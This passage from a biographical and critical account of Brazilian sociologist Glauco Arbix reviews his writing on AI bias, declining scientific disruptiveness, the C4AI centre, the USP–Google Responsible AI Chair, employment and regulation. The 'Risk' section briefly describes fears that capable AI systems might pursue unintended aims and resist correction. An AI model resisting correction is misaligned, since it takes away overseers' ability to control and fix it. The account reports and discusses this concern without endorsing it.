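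He was less careful in his enthusiasm for the science. He wrote that several advances of 2023 would have been hard to achieve without AI: a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease, the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, a malaria vaccine, and AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He described AI's contribution only for AlphaFold2.

### Differing values and hidden prejudice

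Developers try to align AI systems with human values, partly by having people rate a model's answers and training the model on the ratings. Arbix saw a basic complication in this, because human values differ between people and change over time. He had similarly written in 2020 that ethical principles vary with time and place, and that researchers should not treat this diversity as an obstacle to eliminate. Yet he had also recommended human rights as a common standard. The two positions are compatible if rights set a minimum and each society decides the rest, but he did not say what that minimum would include.

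Whatever values developers choose, they must still get a system to follow them, and the study Arbix cited in this passage examines that problem. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models short texts in either African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. One of their two sets of texts paired 2,019 tweets with translations into the other dialect, so that only the dialect differed. The models associated the African American English texts with words such as "lazy" and "dirty" and with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where such a text was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English.

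Arbix reported the central finding correctly but got several details wrong. He wrote that the researchers had tested five of the most popular chatbots. They had tested five language models in 12 versions, and three of the five (GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5) were older models that few people had ever used as chatbots. He also wrote that adding more data and training with human feedback could produce nearly the opposite of the intended effect. The researchers had varied the size of the models, not the amount of data, and found more hidden prejudice in larger models. Human feedback concealed the prejudice without reducing it. Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, which had received such training, gave much more favourable stereotypes than GPT-3 when asked directly about African Americans, but its hidden stereotypes were not significantly different.

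Arbix saw prejudice in data and algorithms as a sign of a lack of diversity among AI researchers. Hofmann and colleagues traced such prejudice to web text and to developers who filter out open racism but have no measures against hidden racism. A more diverse team might notice this gap sooner, though the study did not test that.

### Is science becoming less disruptive?

Arbix ended with a larger hope, that AI might help science recover its capacity for breakthroughs. He relied on a study in Nature, which he said covered 45 million articles and 39 million patents. The correct number of patents is 3.9 million, so he or an editor probably dropped the decimal comma. In that study, *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk measured whether later researchers who cite a work also cite what came before it. For each paper, they counted the works from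 the next five years that cited the paper but none of its references (F), those that cited both (B), and those that cited only the references (R). The score, (F − B) / (F + B + R), runs from −1, for work that consolidates existing knowledge, to 1, for work that displaces it. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Between 1945 and 2010, the average in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 to 0.

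Arbix wrote that the number of papers had grown but the number of disruptive ones had not. This is accurate, since the number of highly disruptive papers stayed nearly constant. He offered four possible explanations: scientists overwhelmed by accumulated knowledge may choose safe topics, funding may not have kept up, pressure to publish may discourage bold experiments, or existing methods and theories may be nearly exhausted. He thought the last was the most relevant to AI, but it fits the study by Park and colleagues worst. They doubted that researchers had simply used up the easy discoveries, since different fields would be unlikely to run out at similar rates, and they linked the decline to scientists' drawing on a narrower range of earlier work.

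The decline itself is now in dispute. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) noticed that a paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Of 100 such papers they checked, 93 did have references that the database had missed. Such gaps are more common in older records, so early science looks more disruptive than it was. Nature published their critique in August 2026 together with a reply. Vincent Ginis, who led the critics' research, said in a statement published by Vrije Universiteit Brussel that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but that this does not show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

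In an earlier version of the reply, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, objected that a fifth of the critics' matched sample was not research at all. It included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which have no references to lose. They also found that, after allowing for papers without references, the score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. Both sides may be largely right. A fall of 0.082 is substantial on this scale, but it is less than a quarter of the original fall in the physical sciences. (The comparison is rough, because the smaller figure covers all the fields studied and also adjusts for changes in citation habits.)

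Other evidence also points to some decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline, including several that did not use citations. The list is not neutral, since the three researchers who wrote the 2023 study helped to compile it. A journalist who reviewed the dispute in The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* considered the question unsettled.

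The 2023 data stop in 2010, before deep learning spread through science, so they cannot show whether AI helps. Some of the exceptions Wu and colleagues list are more relevant to Arbix's hope. One study found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, and another found the same for economics papers related to machine learning after 2010. A third found that AI researchers who moved from universities to companies later produced less disruptive work. This finding supports Arbix's complaint about corporate control better than anything he cited for it.

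## C4AI, the Responsible AI Chair and his public commentary

In 2024 Arbix complained that a few giant corporations controlled AI. He was then a researcher at a centre partly funded by IBM, and his author note gave the centre's full name, which includes IBM's.

C4AI receives a grant from IBM and FAPESP, and USP matches it with staff and space. The grant is part of a FAPESP programme that gives long-term funding to engineering research on broad themes. The aeronautical engineering school ITA and the private universities PUC-SP and FEI also take part.

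IBM also helps to run the centre. The director, Fabio Cozman, is an engineering professor at USP, but the deputy director, Claudio Pinhanez, manages a research group at IBM's Brazilian laboratory. An executive committee manages the centre, and a steering committee and a strategy committee supervise it. Much of the research is technical, such as work on combining machine learning with formal reasoning, but C4AI also supports studies of AI's social and economic effects.

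### His posts at C4AI

Arbix seems to have had two jobs at C4AI. In one, he and the political scientist João Paulo Veiga led the research group on AI and society. C4AI's *AI Humanity*, an undated team list whose file name suggests 2022, names 16 members, including the two leaders. They came from law, engineering, communications and other fields, and one was Salerno, with whom Arbix had started the Innovation Observatory. His role as co-leader is probably the post that his University of São Paulo profile on BrCris calls head of the humanities area. The profile is also undated, but its Portuguese text mentions his 2022 stay in Wisconsin, so he was using the title in 2022 or later.

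His other job, as impact coordinator, was to get the centre's work used outside it. The impact team works with companies, start-ups and governments, supports shared collections of data and code, and aims to take part in debates on AI policy. The centre's leadership page lists him as on leave from this post, with Veiga acting for him, but gives no date or reason. Further down, the same page still lists him and Pinhanez as the coordinators of partnerships, with no mention of leave. By mid-2024 his author note described him only as a researcher at the centre.

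C4AI's *Events History* records some of Arbix's public activities. He discussed AI with Cozman in August 2019, a year before the centre opened. He spoke on the national AI strategy in May 2021, on rebuilding Brazil's science policy in April 2022, and on ChatGPT in spring 2023. Veiga spoke more often about law, taking part in three events on regulating AI between November 2021 and August 2022. The list leaves out meetings with companies, which may have been much of an impact coordinator's work.

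### The Responsible AI Chair

A chair at the IEA is a research programme with an invited leader, not a professor's permanent job. USP and Google launched the Responsible AI Chair there on 2 December 2025. The same day, Pacheco and colleagues wrote in the business newspaper Valor Econômico that the chair was meant to produce knowledge and help Brazil develop transparent and inclusive AI that reduces inequality, widens access to health care, improves education and strengthens democratic institutions. It would also train students and professionals, arrange exchanges in Brazil and abroad, and contribute to public debate.

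The article's third author, Alexandre Freire, is a senior engineering director at Google, responsible for privacy, security and user protection. He is not the sociologist Freire who wrote with Arbix in 2019. Valor was to have a seat on the chair's council, so the newspaper was not a neutral place to announce the chair.

The authors said the chair would learn from rich countries and from simpler uses of AI elsewhere, such as systems that help farm workers in Kenya or detect fake medicines in Nigeria. Arbix had long considered such borrowing a form of innovation.

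Pacheco, who leads the chair, has more experience running institutions than AI research projects. He trained as an engineer at ITA and later became its rector. He was also executive secretary of the science ministry, president of the national research centre CNPEM, and chief executive of FAPESP for nine years, during which it agreed to fund C4AI. Arbix told the launch audience that Pacheco was certainly no programmer, but knew Brazil's science system like nobody else and was good at bringing people together. Arbix called him the "maestro" of the project.

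Arbix's own position in the chair is less clear. Throughout his speech he used "we" to describe its work, such as going to Google and inviting Pacheco. He was evidently one of its organisers, but neither the speech nor the Valor article mentions a title for him.

In 2026, more than six months after its launch, the chair was still recruiting researchers. IEA-USP's *Resultado final* (2026) reports the outcome of a call, dated 25 June, for a postdoctoral fellowship under the chair. Five people applied, and the institute ranked three.

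### Google as a partner

The partnership is somewhat at odds with Arbix's complaint a year earlier. Google is plainly one of the giant corporations he meant, much more so than IBM, which has a smaller role in today's most advanced AI.

He addressed the matter briefly in his speech, saying that USP had approached Google because Brazil needed to learn, absorb and develop AI quickly. He described the company as a different kind of institution from a university, but open to dialogue and willing to invest more in Brazil. He said the partners would overcome any differences that arose through permanent dialogue and mutual respect.

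Parts of this answer are good. In 2024 he had asked public authorities to set limits on the use, research and development of AI. A university can work with a company that the state regulates, so his complaint did not rule out a partnership. He had also attacked the industry while working at a centre that received IBM funding, which is some evidence that a sponsor does not silence him.

But the chair intends to work on regulation, and Google has a direct interest in what Brazilian law will require of it. Dialogue and respect help when partners misunderstand each other, but much less when a researcher reaches a conclusion that would cost the sponsor money. A written guarantee that the chair chooses its own subjects and publishes without Google's approval would answer the objection better. Arbix did not mention one in the speech, and neither did the three authors in Valor.

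The article already shows one effect of writing with a sponsor. It attributes AI's problems to training data, the design of algorithms, people's habits, and older rules that do not always protect society. It leaves out the concentration of power in a few companies, which was central to Arbix's argument in 2024. It also describes responsibility for AI as collective, whereas in 2024 he wanted governments to restrain the companies. A Google director could hardly have signed his earlier argument, and Arbix may have thought the chair justified the omission.

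The benefit to Brazil is also uncertain. Google planned to open an engineering office in 2026 at the Institute for Technological Research (IPT) in São Paulo and to hire Brazilians to work on products that billions of people use. Such jobs could keep skilled people in the country, but could also draw them away from Brazilian companies, which Arbix had spent years urging to innovate. Much would depend on whether engineers later left Google to work for local firms or start their own.

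### Work

Arbix discussed employment at some length in October 2018, at a meeting of Brazilian and German researchers at FAPESP's headquarters. He presented a study of how new technology affects workers' jobs, skills and incomes. About 40 people had worked on it, and the industry ministry and ABDI had commissioned it. He said that the effect of technologies such as AI was very hard to measure and that the available figures conflicted. André Julião, who covered the meeting for FAPESP's news agency, gave these examples:

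| Forecaster | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Frey | 1 billion worldwide | no figure | 2022 |
| World Economic Forum | more than 7 million in 15 countries | 2 million | 2020 |
| Gartner, a consultancy | 1.8 million worldwide | 2.3 million | 2020 |
| International Federation of Robotics | none | 1.9–3.5 million | 2021 |

These forecasts are only roughly comparable because they cover different years and places. Julião placed Thomas Frey at Oxford, apparently confusing the American futurist with the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey. The forecast was badly wrong, since far fewer than a billion jobs had disappeared by 2022.

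The World Economic Forum's figures imply a net loss of about five million jobs, while Gartner's imply a gain of half a million. If forecasts of that size were right, the total would hardly change in a world workforce of more than three billion, and the main difficulty would be that people who lost their jobs could not do the new ones.

Arbix proposed that companies, with help from the state, retrain the employees whose jobs they were going to automate. He preferred this to a universal minimum income or a tax on robots that replace workers, which others had suggested. Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen, a professor at the Technical University of Dortmund, presented similar findings from Germany, which showed a moderate loss of jobs and a large change in the skills employers need. He added that social policy and economic conditions strongly influence how automation spreads, a point close to Arbix's objection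 to technological determinism. Arbix thought Brazil's late start still left time to reorganise, and Hirsch-Kreinsen thought it could let the country avoid mistakes others had made.

Companies have limited reasons to retrain workers as Arbix asked. Retraining pays only if the company has other work for the same people, and a competitor may hire them afterward. This strengthens his case for public help, much as the risk of failure strengthened his case for public research funding. But his proposal offers little to the roughly two in five Brazilian workers in informal jobs, many of whom have no employer to retrain them.

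By the launch of the chair in 2025, he was more worried, and spoke of strong signs that AI was harming work and democracy. He also said that responsible AI extends human action and thought instead of replacing them. That aim is clear enough, but employers will largely decide whether it is achieved. If an AI system halves the time a law firm needs to draft a contract, the firm can use the same system to serve twice as many clients or to employ half as many lawyers.

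His remark in the same speech about the falling cost of cognition also weakens his earlier case for retraining. In 2018 a clerk whose job was about to disappear could reasonably retrain for work that needed more judgement. AI systems have since begun to do that kind of work too, so a retrained employee may face the same problem a few years later.

### Universities

On 21 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, C4AI listed a talk or article by Arbix, who argued in its title that universities have an obligation to study ChatGPT and show its defects and virtues. A month earlier, USP had held a public discussion of the chatbot's implications for the university.

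The case for this duty is stronger if, as he wrote the following year, companies rather than universities now lead AI development. A university that cannot afford to build an AI system can still test one, and it has less reason than the seller to hide the faults. The dialect study he cited in 2024 was a test of this kind. Outsiders still depend on companies for access, which is one practical argument for working with Google.

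At the launch in 2025, he said that USP could greatly expand AI research, encourage young students to enter the field and train qualified professionals. In Valor, he and his co-authors noted that AI was leading the world's main universities to redesign their teaching and research.

Arbix also reached listeners outside the university through a column on Rádio USP, the university's radio station. *Inovações na ciência e tecnologia guiam nova coluna da Rádio USP*, an announcement by USP's innovation agency, AUSPIN, described the column as covering innovations in every field and the importance of knowledge to society's development. He also commented on subjects other than technology. In a 2023 item in Jornal da USP, he discussed the return of a federal council on economic and social development, which had added "sustainable" to its name. The council brings together employers, unions and others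 to advise the president, and was a natural subject for Arbix because he had written his doctorate on the car industry's chamber.

### Risk

At the launch, Arbix said that the chair's members were not driven by infatuation with a new technology, nor were they "neo-Luddites" who see the apocalypse on the horizon. He accepted that AI carries risks of bias, disinformation and poor transparency, but said that no country, government or university could do without AI or play it down.

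This is sensible as a guide to policy, but it does not answer people who fear a catastrophe. They argue that very capable systems might pursue aims their makers did not intend and resist correction. People can believe that without opposing machines in general, so comparing them with the Luddites misses their point. Arbix had put the subject aside in 2020 because he thought human-like AI was very far away. Five years later he gave no new reason for dismissing it.

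The dangers Arbix and his co-authors described in Valor come mainly from faulty data, poor design and people who misuse AI. They wanted systems that protect privacy, reduce risk and include safeguards against misuse. The chair's plan to study AI safety could also cover systems that act against their operators' wishes, though Arbix did not mention that possibility.

His language about AI's power was much less moderate than his position on its risks. He told the audience that AI forces humanity to renegotiate its agreements and habits in order to adapt and survive. A few sentences later he rejected technological determinism and said that AI's course was still in dispute. The two claims are consistent only if people can choose how AI develops but cannot choose to avoid it, which seems to be his view. That view gives regulation a large role.

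### Regulation and national strategy

Arbix said at the launch that regulation could "perfectly" balance the safety of society with innovation. That is too optimistic. Some rules help both, for example when clear standards make hospitals more willing to buy a diagnostic system, but others delay good systems along with bad ones, for example by requiring a test that takes a year. In 2024 he had written that the state was obliged to set limits, including on research, so his emphasis had since moved some way towards innovation.

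In Valor he and his co-authors recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets a company try a new system for a limited time and under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. A bank, for example, could use a new credit model to offer loans to a few thousand customers while officials check whom it refuses. The officials could then base rules on that evidence. However, the customers bear part of the risk, and a small trial may miss rare errors that would harm many people once the whole country used the system. A regulator that works closely with a company for months may also come to share its views.

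Bill 2338/2023, Brazil's proposed AI law, already provides for sandboxes. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans the most dangerous uses and places extra duties on high-risk systems. The bill passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies. A year later, Pacheco and colleagues described the debate as fully under way. They noted that the bill approaches AI through risk governance, but did not say whether Congress should pass it or what it should change. That is surprisingly cautious for an article about responsible AI, perhaps because Google helped write it.

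The authors did, however, call two federal policies positive steps. The science ministry issued the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy in April 2021, under President Jair Bolsonaro. Lula's government followed it with the PBIA, which set out R$23 billion of investment for 2024–2028. The authors still considered a leap in digital infrastructure and training more than urgent.

In Valor, Arbix did not ask whether either had enough money or few enough priorities, two of the tests he had applied to earlier industrial policies in 2017. The PBIA does have money, but less than it may seem. Inova Empresa started with R$32.9 billion in 2013, and Brazilian prices nearly doubled over the next 11 years, so the PBIA is worth well under half as much in real terms.

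He did not claim, in his speech or the article, to have helped draft the strategy, the plan or the bill. A month after the strategy was published, he discussed it on a panel at C4AI with Paulo Alvim, then the science ministry's secretary for innovation. The bill originated in a draft written in 2022 by a Senate commission of 18 jurists, which did not include Arbix.
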